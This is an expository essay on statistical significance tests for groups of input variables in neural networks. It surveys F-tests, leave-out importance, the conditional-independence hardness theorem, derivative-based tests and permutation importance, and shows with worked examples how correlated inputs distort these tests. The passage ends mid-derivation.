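# Testing whether groups of input variables matter in neural networks

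## What it means to test whether a group of variables matters

A neural network is a prediction function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs come close to known outcomes, such as a diagnosis, a house price, or a patient's age. Networks often predict well, but their weights do not correspond to single inputs as the coefficients of a linear regression do. A doctor who uses a network to predict a disease from several hundred blood markers therefore cannot look at coefficients to find out whether the liver markers contribute anything. A significance test for a group of inputs is meant to provide an answer with a known error rate.

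Each observation consists of inputs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ and an outcome $Y$. The group being tested is a set $S$ of inputs, usually correlated with one another. We write $X_S$ for the inputs in the group and $X_{-S}$ for all the others. A loss function, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, measures how bad a prediction is. The analyst fits a model on training data and then computes its average loss on separate test data, because a flexible model can memorise its training data and look better than it is. The full model has access to all inputs, and the reduced model is trained without the group.

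A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is some version of "the group does not matter". The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one in the data. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%. Two numbers describe how good the test is. The type-I error rate is the share of irrelevant groups that the test declares relevant, and it should not exceed the level. Power is the share of relevant groups that the test detects. Neither number means much without the other, because a test that never rejects the null hypothesis has a type-I error rate of zero but also zero power.

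### How a linear model tests a group

Linear regression has had a test of this kind for a century. The model is $Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and the null hypothesis sets every slope in the group to zero. The analyst fits the full and the reduced model, adds up the squared errors of each (SSE), and computes

$$F = \frac{(SSE_{reduced} - SSE_{full})/r}{SSE_{full}/(n-k)}$$

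where $r$ is the number of variables in the group, $n$ the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients in the full model. The numerator is the improvement per variable in the group, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise.

Penn State's *MLR Model Evaluation*, a lesson on multiple regression, gives an example from an experiment on 32 rabbits. Researchers induced heart attacks and cooled some hearts early, some late and some not at all. The full model predicts the amount of damaged tissue from the size of the region at risk and a group of two yes/no variables, one for early cooling and one for late. Dropping this group raises the sum of squared errors from 0.545 to 0.879, which gives $F = 8.59$ and a p-value of 0.0012, so cooling matters even for hearts with equal regions at risk.

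The analyst could instead have tested the two cooling variables one at a time. Penn State advises against this because each additional test adds another chance of a wrong conclusion.

The p-value of 0.0012 depends on the errors being independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Under those assumptions and the null hypothesis, $F$ follows a known distribution whatever the true values of the other slopes. Lei and Bickel (2019), in *An Assumption-Free Exact Test For Fixed-Design Linear Models With Exchangeable Errors*, call a test exact if its type-I error rate stays at or below the chosen level in samples of any size. The F-test is exact when the errors are normal. Lei and Bickel knew of no earlier test that was exact under reasonably general conditions. Their own test assumes only that reordering the errors doesn't change their joint distribution, but at the 5% level it needs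 more than 19 observations for every slope outside the group.

All of this assumes that the mean of the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses an example, for another purpose, in which this assumption fails. Two fair coins are tossed, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The coins determine $Y$ completely, yet the best linear model has slopes of zero on both, so an F-test has no effect to detect. A neural network can easily represent the rule, which is the attraction of building a test on one, but the null hypothesis can then no longer be stated in terms of slopes.

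### Three hypotheses that are easy to confuse

Without slopes, "the group does not matter" can mean at least three things:

1. The fitted model does not use the group: changing $X_S$ leaves its predictions as they were.
2. The best possible prediction is no better with the group than without it.
3. The outcome is independent of the group once all the other inputs are known. This is the conditional null hypothesis.

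Whether the fitted model uses the group is a fact about one trained model, so an analyst can check it without a p-value by changing the group's values and seeing whether the predictions move. They nearly always do. In the rabbit model, the fitted slope for late cooling is −0.066, so the model uses late cooling, although the t-test for that slope (p = 0.32) gives little reason to think it differs from zero among rabbits in general. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which two inputs were almost exact copies of each other and had nothing to do with the outcome. The linear model they trained on 70% of the data still contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Its two parts cancel as long as the inputs agree, so the term adds almost nothing to the prediction error, but the model still uses both irrelevant inputs.

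The opposite mistake is possible too. As Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, point out, an input of great predictive value can look unimportant merely because a given algorithm makes little use of it. They therefore define importance without reference to any trained model. Let $V(f)$ measure how well a prediction function $f$ does in the whole population, with higher values better. Let $f_0$ be the best function of all the inputs, and $f_{0,-S}$ the best function among those that do not depend on the group. The leave-out importance of the group is

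$$\psi_S = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-S}).$$

Leave-out importance can never be negative, because a function with access to the group can always ignore it. For a numerical outcome, $V$ is often R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain: $V(f) = 1 - E[(Y - f(X))^2]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The best function is then the average outcome given the inputs. For a yes/no outcome, $V$ can be classification accuracy, $V(f) = P(f(X) = Y)$, and the best function picks the more probable answer. In units of squared error, leave-out importance is the rise in the lowest achievable error when the analyst withholds the group. Estimating it requires approximating the best functions with and without the group from data.

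Zero leave-out importance and the conditional null hypothesis are closely related statements about the population. In *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, Dai, Shen and Pan (2021) prove that the conditional null hypothesis implies zero leave-out importance under any loss function. The converse fails for squared error but holds for some losses, including cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted probability distribution and penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

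A group that changes only the variance of the outcome shows why. The example follows one by Ewald and colleagues, with different numbers. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin and $X_2$ an independent normal variable, and let $Y$ be $X_2$ plus normal noise. The noise has standard deviation 1 when the coin shows tails and 3 when it shows heads. The best prediction under squared error is $X_2$, whatever the coin shows. Its expected squared error is 5, the average of 1 and 9, with or without the coin, so the coin's leave-out importance is zero. But the coin does carry information about $Y$, because the chance that $Y$ lands more than 3 units from $X_2$ is 0.3% after tails and 32% after heads.

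Classification accuracy can also fail to show that a variable matters. Suppose a marker splits patients into two equal halves, with a 60% risk of disease in one half and 90% in the other. The most accurate classifier predicts disease for every patient and is right 75% of the time, with or without the marker. The marker therefore has zero importance under accuracy, although it has positive importance under cross-entropy (about 0.06, in natural-log units). Most doctors would want to know it.

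Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, give conditions under which the best prediction ignores a single input exactly when the conditional null hypothesis holds for that input. One condition is additive noise, meaning that $Y$ equals a function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of them. The coin example violates this condition. Another is that the outcome is yes/no, so the probability of "yes" determines its whole distribution. Even then, accuracy misses changes in that probability that do not flip the predicted answer, as in the marker example. They consider both conditions standard and add that selection procedures built on predictive models can generally capture only effects on the mean.

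This difference determines what counts as a false positive. Correctly rejecting zero leave-out importance also justifies rejecting the conditional null hypothesis, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a test that detects the coin's effect on the spread of $Y$ is right to reject the conditional null hypothesis, but rejecting zero leave-out importance on that basis would be a type-I error.

### Conditional and marginal importance

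We can also ask whether the group helps predict the outcome on its own, ignoring the other inputs. Statisticians call this marginal association, as opposed to conditional association, which takes the other inputs as known. Neither implies the other. In the two-coin example, each coin is marginally unrelated to $Y$, since knowing one coin leaves the chance of a mismatch at one half. But each coin determines $Y$ once the other is known. Ewald and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the outcome equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$. Here $X_2$ predicts the outcome well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

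Both questions can be worth asking. The same researchers give the example of a doctor, who may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease (a marginal question) or whether measuring a particular biomarker is necessary for the best prediction (a conditional question). The F-test and leave-out importance are both conditional. In the rabbit example, the F-test assessed whether cooling mattered when the region at risk was already in the model.

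### Why correlated variables need a joint test

Suppose two normal inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Let $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. Given both inputs, the best prediction is $x_1 + x_2$, and its expected squared error is 1.

If we withhold $x_1$, the best prediction of it from $x_2$ is $0.95x_2$, with error variance $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The best prediction of $y$ is then $1.95x_2$, with squared error 1.0975. The leave-out importance of $x_1$ is therefore 0.0975, and by symmetry that of $x_2$ is the same. If we withhold both variables, the best prediction is the average of $y$, and the squared error rises by the variance of $x_1 + x_2$, which is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$. Withholding both lowers R-squared by 80 percentage points, while withholding either one alone lowers it by 2.

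The single-variable figure is a case of a formula in Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*. In a linear model, the leave-out importance of one input is its squared slope times the variance that remains in that input after the best prediction from all the others. The slope here is 1 at any correlation. Only the remaining variance changes:

| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Rise in squared error without $x_1$ | Rise without both |
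|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 3.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 3.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 3.98 |

As the correlation between the two variables grows, the pair becomes more important and each variable becomes less important. An analyst who tests only single variables may find nothing, even when the two together explain most of the variation in the outcome. With a correlation of 0.95 and 40 observations, the ordinary t-test for $x_1$ detects its effect about half the time, while the F-test for the pair almost always detects their joint effect.

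Dai and colleagues give an example with weaker signals. They simulated 1,000 observations of five correlated inputs, the first three of which each had a small effect on the outcome. Their two joint tests of those three inputs gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.018. One existing method, which tests inputs one at a time, gave 0.132, 0.791 and 0.180 for the same three, and another gave 0.840, 0.045 and 0.064. This is only weak evidence for grouping, because it comes from one simulated dataset and the methods also differ in other ways. Images are an extreme case, since a region of a scan may matter to a diagnosis even though no single pixel does.

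In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) make the general case for testing variables in groups. Correlations above 0.8 are known to be hard for single-variable methods, at least with linear models, and testing thousands of variables one by one takes a lot of computation. A joint test has more power, but its result is less specific. In their simulations, a group counts as important if at least one of its variables helped to generate the outcome, so rejecting the null hypothesis for a group of fifty does not identify which variables did.

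### Near-duplicates outside the group

Grouping helps only if the group contains all the correlated variables. In the earlier example, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ had importance 3.9. If the dataset also held an almost exact copy of $x_1$ that was left out of the group, the pair's importance would drop to about 0.1, because the copy could stand in for $x_1$ and predict most of $x_2$. Adding a similar copy of $x_2$ would bring the importance close to zero, even though the relation between $y$ and the pair had not changed. The choice of groups is therefore a substantive part of any such test.

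Verdinelli and Wasserman call the effect "correlation distortion". They accept that the zero is technically correct, since a duplicate can be removed without losing accuracy, but they worry that users will conclude that the outcome does not depend on the variable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether the overlap should be discounted depends on the purpose. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, and someone who wants to know what each adds should want the overlap discounted. They seem to be right about tests of the conditional null hypothesis, which concerns what the group adds to the other variables. A group with a near-perfect copy elsewhere in the data adds almost nothing, so a non-significant result in that case means that the group is replaceable, not that it is irrelevant to the outcome.

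To correct for the overlap, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing a variable's leave-out importance by the part of its variance that the other inputs don't explain. In the example this gives $0.0975/0.0975 = 1$, the squared slope. But as the correlation approaches 1, both numbers in this ratio approach 0. In an earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they accept that a confidence interval for perfectly correlated variables should be infinitely long, because no data could separate one variable's importance from that of the others.

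## Why mathematics offers no ready p-value for a trained network

The F-test works for a linear model because, when the group is irrelevant, its true slopes are zero and the drop in squared error follows a known distribution. Neither fact holds for a neural network.

### Different weights can give the same function

Take a network with a single layer of $K$ hidden units between the inputs and the output:

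$$f(x) = c + v_1\,\psi(w_1^\top x + u_1) + \dots + v_K\,\psi(w_K^\top x + u_K)$$

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve $\psi$, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) calls a transformation of the weights with this property a parameter symmetry. With 25 hidden units there are about $10^{25}$ possible orderings, and the unit in position 3 after one training run may be in position 17 after another. The weight from the first liver marker to hidden unit 3 therefore has no fixed meaning.

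Reordering the hidden units would do little harm by itself, because the null hypothesis could still be that every weight leading out of the group is zero. But the effects of nonzero weights can also cancel. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions add up to zero. An input that feeds only these two units has no effect on the prediction, however large its weights are.

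Redundant units also break the usual theory of standard errors. That theory requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their true values. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Changing those weights doesn't affect the fit, so the matrix has no inverse. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) contrasts this with logistic regression, where the matrix is invertible whenever the input varies at all. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) recounts that Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which the smallest sigmoid network for a given function, which has no redundant units, is essentially unique. But we should expect redundant units when the group being tested is irrelevant,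 because any hidden unit that responds only to that group has nothing to contribute.

The likelihood ratio test, a general relative of the F-test, has the same problem. It compares how well the full and reduced models fit, and in large samples its statistic usually follows a chi-square distribution under the null hypothesis. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) treats cases where it does not, such as a mixture of several populations in which one has a share of zero. The data then contain no information about that population's parameters, and much the same is true for the parameters of a superfluous hidden unit.

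### Training error and training noise

Instead of examining the weights, an analyst can compare the errors of the full and reduced models. On training data this comparison favours the full model, which can reproduce the reduced model's predictions and has extra freedom to fit noise. The same bias in linear regression has a known size, because each irrelevant input lowers the sum of squared errors by the noise variance on average. The F-test accounts for this by dividing the improvement by the number of variables in the group. How much noise a network fits depends on its architecture, the length of training and any penalty on the weights, and no simple count of variables corrects for it.

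Keeping one model and replacing the group's values with artificial ones does not remove the bias. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, note that this comparison needs data independent of the model, even if the artificial values come from exactly the right distribution. The model was trained on the real values, so they give a lower loss than the artificial ones even for an irrelevant input. Separate test data solve this but leave less data for training. In one of the paper's simulations with 300 observations, setting some aside lowered the R-squared of a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) from 0.91 to 0.886.

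Test data don't remove the randomness of training. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the observations in random batches, so two runs on the same data produce different functions. Suppose two such runs use the same inputs and produce networks with true squared errors of 1.000 and 1.004, and the difference between their losses on a single observation has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 test observations, the standard error of the average difference is 0.001. The gap is therefore four standard errors, and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.001.

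That p-value is correct for these two networks. But if the analyst had trained one of them without the liver markers, they might wrongly attribute the gap to the markers. A larger test set makes this mistake more likely because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the gap between the runs. Averaging several runs of each model helps, but multiplies the computation needed for training.

Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, list training noise among the reasons a formula for the null distribution is hard to obtain. They add that much of the existing theory assumes training reaches the best possible weights, which may be impossible to verify.

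### No useful test is valid for every distribution

Perfect training would not be enough either. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on all tests of the conditional null hypothesis, with or without a network. Suppose the group, the outcome and the other inputs are continuous. Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the set of all their joint distributions for which the conditional null hypothesis holds. The theorem is that if a test has

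$$P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \quad \text{under every distribution in } \mathcal{P}_0,$$

then it also has $P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha$ under every distribution outside $\mathcal{P}_0$. At the 5% level, such a test detects a relevant group at most 5% of the time. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. This holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

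The idea of the proof is to hide the group inside another input. Shah and Peters use binary digits, but decimals show the same thing:

1. Suppose a test rejects more than 5% of the time under some distribution $Q$ in which the group matters.
2. Round the group's value and write it into the far decimal places of another input. If the other input is 0.417 and the group's value is 0.83, the other input becomes 0.4170000083.
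3. Anyone who knows this new input can now read off the group's rounded value, so the group adds nothing. With a little independent noise to keep the variables continuous, and too little to blur the hidden digits, the conditional null hypothesis holds exactly.
4. The new data differ from data drawn from $Q$ only in tiny amounts, so the test still rejects more than 5% of the time. It is therefore not valid for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}_0$.

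Step 4 is the hard part, because a test's rejection rule could depend on digits far past the decimal point. Shah and Peters approximate the rule with a finite collection of boxes, then show that at least one of many ways of hiding the digits works.

The theorem also applies to tests of leave-out importance. The conditional null hypothesis implies zero leave-out importance, so a test that is valid whenever this importance is zero is also valid throughout $\mathcal{P}_0$ and therefore has no power.

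The theorem does not apply to tests of marginal association, because shuffling the group against the outcome gives a valid test whatever the distribution. Nor does it apply when the other inputs take only a few values, because the analyst can test for an association within each combination of values and combine the results. It can still apply when the outcome is yes/no, since only the other inputs need to be continuous. Most importantly, the theorem concerns tests that must be valid under every distribution in $\mathcal{P}_0$. An analyst who can rule out some of these distributions, such as those with information hidden in the ninth decimal place, may have a test with real power.

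Shah and Peters also give a less contrived example than a blood marker that carries another marker's value in its ninth decimal. They generated an input $Z$ and two variables that each equal the same wavy function of $Z$ plus independent noise, so the two variables are independent once $Z$ is known. For samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, they could make the function wavy enough to push a test's type-I error rate above 5%. The test relied on regressions that missed the waves, so the same waves remained in the residuals of both variables and looked like an association.

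Errors of this kind are probably the more serious threat in practice. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) stress estimation errors in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* and argue that hidden dependence does not seem to explain why popular tests fail so often.

### Assumptions that make a test possible

One way round the theorem is to assume that the learner approaches the truth fast enough as the data grow. Shah and Peters build a test on this assumption, the generalised covariance measure. For a single variable $X_j$ in the group, the analyst predicts both $X_j$ and $Y$ from the inputs outside the group, with any regression method, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation to get $R_i$. The statistic is

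$$T_j = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\text{mean of the } R_i}{\text{standard deviation of the } R_i}.$$

Under the conditional null hypothesis, $T_j$ is approximately standard normal in large samples if the regressions are good enough. To test a group, the analyst compares the largest $|T_j|$ with the largest of several simulated normal variables with the same correlations.

"Good enough" means that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, shrinks faster than $1/n$. This holds if each error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With one other input, this is a mild requirement. With $d$ other inputs and no simplifying structure, at least one of the two true functions must have roughly $d/2$ derivatives, which means ten for twenty inputs. No one can confirm this smoothness from the data, although Shah and Peters argue that judging a regression method is at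 least a familiar task.

The test can also miss a real dependence. In the example of two coins, where $Y$ is 1 if they differ, the first coin and $Y$ have a covariance of +1/4 when the second coin shows 0 and −1/4 when it shows 1. These average to zero, so the test has no power. Applying the test to transformed variables, such as the product of the two centred coins, would reveal the relation, but the analyst has to choose the transformation without looking at the data.

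Leave-group-out refitting relies on fast convergence too, and has the further problem that its standard error vanishes when the group is irrelevant.

A different approach assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the group given the other inputs. The analyst can then draw artificial values that are irrelevant by construction and compare the real values with them. The resulting tests are exact even with a poor learner. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in clinical trials, where researchers control the inputs, in genetics, and where inputs without outcomes are plentiful.

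The remaining option is to test only the fitted model and make no claim about the population. If the network is held fixed, its error on test data, with or without the group's real values, is a simple average, so standard statistical methods apply. This requires no assumption about how well the network learned. But the result describes only that network, which may use an irrelevant group or fail to use a relevant one.

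### Tests based on the network's derivatives

Another line of work looks for a quantity inside the network that could play the part of a slope. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is a natural candidate. It is the rate at which the prediction changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed, and it depends on the function alone, so interchangeable weights do not matter. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test whether the average squared derivative of the true regression function $f_0$ is zero. Writing $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to $x_j$, they estimate this quantity, $\lambda_j$, from the fitted network $f_n$:

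$$\lambda_j = E\big[(\partial_j f_0(X))^2\big], \qquad \hat\lambda_j = \frac{(\partial_j f_n(X_1))^2 + \dots + (\partial_j f_n(X_n))^2}{n}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. If $f_0$ is linear, $\lambda_j$ is the squared slope. Standard software computes the derivatives efficiently, and the analyst doesn't have to train a second network.

Horel and Giesecke prove that under the null hypothesis a rescaled version of $\hat\lambda_j$ converges to a mixture of chi-square variables. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose number grows with the sample size at a limited rate. It requires a bound on the richness of the set of possible functions, and the best bounds they knew of for deeper networks were too weak. The inputs must be continuous, with positive density throughout a box, which excludes yes/no variables and inputs that exactly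 duplicate each other. Training must also come close to the optimum. The limiting distribution depends on an unknown bound on the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives. Setting this bound too high reduces the test's power, and setting it too low produces false positives. Horel and Giesecke estimate the bound by adding artificial noise inputs and measuring the statistic for them.

Their simulation had 100,000 training observations and eight inputs, seven of them relevant through squares, products, a cosine and other terms. Across 250 datasets the test detected all seven every time, while a linear t-test detected six of them in only 5–10% of datasets. For the irrelevant input, the outcome depended on how they computed the limiting distribution:

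| Method | Type-I error rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Series of chi-square variables | 35% |
| Simulation with 500 random networks | 0% |
| Linear t-test | 4% |

The perfect power is not very informative, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. The false-positive rates of 35% and 0% are more worrying, since they suggest that the approximation was poor even with 100,000 observations. Horel and Giesecke also report a false-positive rate of 0.4% with correlated inputs, using the random networks. But that simulation left out the hardest case, because the irrelevant input was uncorrelated with all the others.

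Correlation is a particular problem for derivatives. In the earlier example of two irrelevant near-copies, the fitted term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ hardly affects any prediction, yet its average squared derivative is 0.13 for each input. Horel and Giesecke's theory covers one variable at a time. The obvious way to extend their statistic to a group, adding up the squared derivatives, would make the problem worse because the irrelevant pair would score 0.26.

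Depth also makes testing harder, because a deep network can predict well while its derivatives are useless for testing. A function can stay close to the truth and still have very wrong slopes, as a very fine sawtooth does. *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression* (2024) gives an example in which a network with $L$ hidden layers produces a sawtooth whose slopes, relative to its height, grow like $2^L$. The paper proposes smoothing the derivatives before testing.

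Mandel and Barnett keep the average squared derivative but replace the mathematical limit with repeated retraining. They shuffle one input's column, retrain the network on the altered data and recompute the statistic, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these statistics that are at least as large as the original. Because each repetition is a new training run, the comparison includes training noise. The method works for any architecture with computable derivatives, but it requires training 500 extra networks for every input tested.

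With independent inputs and 500 observations, the shuffling test had type-I error rates between 2% and 6%. With realistic correlations taken from concussion questionnaires, the rate for an irrelevant input correlated with relevant ones rose to 9% when the correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and to 32% when they averaged 0.60. Shuffling an input removes its association with the outcome, as intended, but also its correlations with the other inputs. A network trained on the real data can use the irrelevant input as a partial substitute for the relevant inputs it is correlated with, but a shuffled input no longer carries information about them. Shuffling a whole group together would preserve the correlations inside the group, but any correlation with inputs outside it would cause the same problem.

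*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) estimates a few weighted sums of the inputs and feeds them into a deep network. An input's weights in those sums serve as something like a coefficient, and the method uses them to compute a chi-square p-value for that input. This method, too, tests inputs individually rather than in groups.

### A Bayesian ranking of groups

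RATE, short for "relative centrality", handles groups of inputs but does not produce a p-value. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Bayesian networks, in which some or all weights have probability distributions instead of single values. In the paper's version, only the weights of the last layer are random. This makes the predictions random, so each input's "effect size", the covariance between that input and the predictions, is random too.

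They score a group by how much the distribution of all the other effect sizes would change if the group's own effect sizes were zero. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and divide it by the total over all groups, so the scores add up to 1.

In data on about 2,000 mice, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues grouped some 10,000 genetic variants into 3,749 genes. They called a gene significant if its score exceeded 1/3,749, and found 49 such genes for body mass index, several with known links to body weight. This cut-off is the average score, so unless all scores are equal, at least one gene must exceed it, even if no gene is related to body mass. The cut-off therefore does not control the type-I error rate.

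The covariance also measures only the linear part of an input's relation to the predictions. In the two-coin example, the covariance is zero for both coins, even if the network has learned the rule perfectly. The simulations in the paper would not reveal this weakness, because every variable with an interaction effect also had a linear effect.

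## What theory says about shuffling a group in a fitted model

Shuffling deliberately makes a group of variables irrelevant. If an analyst gives each patient the liver markers of another patient picked at random, the markers keep their usual values but lose any connection with the disease. If the network then predicts as well as before, it was gaining nothing from the real markers. The method is popular largely because it needs only one trained network.

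### Three things an analyst can shuffle

The null hypothesis depends on what the analyst shuffles and on whether they retrain the model afterwards:

| Shuffled | Retraining | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The group's rows in test data | No | The fitted model predicts no better with the group's real values than with values from other observations |
| The group's rows in training data | Yes | The group is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together |
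| The outcome | Yes | The outcome is independent of all inputs |

None of these is the conditional null hypothesis. Shuffling the outcome removes its relationship with every input, so if age predicts the disease, this shuffle's null hypothesis is false whether or not the liver markers matter.

Shuffling the group before retraining also breaks its correlation with the other inputs, which is why Mandel and Barnett's test had a type-I error rate of 32%. *Random Forests Based Group Importance Scores and Their Statistical Interpretation* (Wehenkel, Sutera and colleagues, 2018) applies a version of this approach for whole groups to brain scans of 45 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. One of its methods trains 1,000 random forests, each an average of many decision trees, on the real brain regions plus a shuffled copy of every region. A region counts as relevant if it outranks all the shuffled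 copies in more than 95% of the forests. This method has the same weakness, since a region may outrank the copies merely because it correlates with a relevant one.

The rest of this section concerns shuffling in test data, which requires no retraining.

### Joint shuffling

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*, define the importance of a group under joint shuffling as

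$$I_S = E\big[(Y - f(X'_S, X_{-S}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X_S, X_{-S}))^2\big].$$

Here $f$ is the true average outcome given the inputs, and $X'_S$ has the same distribution as the group but is independent of the outcome and the other inputs. To estimate $I_S$, the analyst replaces $f$ with a fitted model and shuffles the whole group with one permutation, so that patient 7 receives all of patient 52's liver markers. Shuffling each marker separately would produce sets of markers that no patient has.

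If the outcome is the sum of a function of the group, a function of the other inputs and noise, then $I_S$ is twice the variance of the group's function. In the earlier example, where $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ with a correlation of 0.95, the pair has an importance of $2 \times 3.9 = 7.8$, while each variable alone has an importance of 2. If the correlation were −0.95, each variable alone would still have an importance of 2, but the pair would have an importance of only 0.2, because the two variables nearly cancel. The importance of a group therefore can't be calculated from the importances of its members alone.

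The factor of two arises because shuffling replaces the real value with a random one, which is a worse guess than the average. Correlation with inputs outside the group has no effect on $I_S$, so an irrelevant group has an importance of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with relevant inputs. This holds for the true function but not for a fitted one.

Gregorutti and colleagues also suggest dividing each group's importance by its number of variables when comparing groups of different sizes. This can change the ranking of groups but not their p-values, because it divides each estimate and its standard error by the same number.

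### From importance to a p-value

Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, turn the importance of a single input into a p-value. Their test, PermFIT, works as follows:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep the rest for validation.
2. Shuffle the input in the validation data. For each observation $i$, compute the change in loss, $d_i = (y_i - \hat f(x_i^{\text{shuffled}}))^2 - (y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2$.
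3. Divide the average of the $d_i$ by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Call the result $z$.
4. Take as the p-value the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

The p-value is one-sided because losing a useful input should raise the loss. With cross-fitting, the folds take turns as validation data, so every observation contributes a $d_i$. For yes/no outcomes, cross-entropy replaces squared error. Mi and colleagues reduce training noise by averaging many networks selected from 100 trained on resampled data.

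PermFIT extends easily to groups. In step 2, the analyst shuffles the rows of the whole group together. Testing fifty groups takes fifty extra rounds of prediction but no extra training.

The p-value is valid for the conditional null hypothesis only if $z$ is approximately standard normal when the group is irrelevant. Mi and colleagues argue that the average $d_i$ of an irrelevant input tends to zero as the amount of data grows, but this is not enough to make the p-value valid when inputs are correlated.

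### Adding up scores from a random forest

Random forests offer another kind of score, which needs no shuffling. Each split in a decision tree divides observations by the value of one input. For a yes/no outcome, a common measure of a split's benefit is how much it reduces impurity, which is the chance that two observations drawn at random from the same branch have different outcomes. An input's score is the sum of these reductions over all splits on that input, each weighted by the share of observations at the split, averaged over the trees.

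Wehenkel and colleagues compare three ways of combining these scores into a group score: the sum, the average and the maximum. Each has a bias, as some invented scores show:

| Group | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 irrelevant variables, 0.01 each | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 strong variable (1.00) and 49 irrelevant ones (0.01 each) | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 10 weak variables, 0.10 each | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

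The sum favours large groups, so here it ranks the irrelevant group first. The average penalises groups in which only a few variables matter. The maximum counts only the most important variable, so it undervalues groups whose information is spread over many weak variables.

In simulations with 500 inputs in 50 groups of random size, the average gave the best rankings and the sum the worst. But the design favoured the average because every variable in a relevant group was a noisy copy of the same signal. If only one marker in a group of fifty were informative, the average would probably do much worse.

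None of the three scores is a p-value. An irrelevant group nearly always gets a positive score, because the forest sometimes splits on its variables by chance. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore add shuffled copies of the groups for comparison.

### Why correlation leads to false positives

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, show that shuffling can make an irrelevant input look important even in a linear model. Suppose $y = x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The input $x_1$ is irrelevant, but its correlation with $x_2$ is 0.8, and both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Training on a limited sample gives the slightly wrong function

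$$\hat f(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.92x_2.$$

Let $r = y - 0.92x_2 = 0.08x_2 + \text{noise}$ be the part of the outcome that the second term leaves unexplained. If shuffling replaces $x_1$ with $x_1'$, the change in loss is

$$d = (r - 0.1x_1')^2 - (r - 0.1x_1)^2 = 0.2\,r\,(x_1 - x_1') + 0.01\,(x_1'^2 - x_1^2).$$

The last term averages to zero because shuffling only reorders the values of $x_1$. The shuffled value $x_1'$ is unrelated to $r$, but the real value is not, since $r$ still contains $0.08x_2$. The average change is therefore

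$$0.2 \times \mathrm{Cov}(r, x_1) = 0.2 \times 0.08 \times 0.8 = 0.0128.$$

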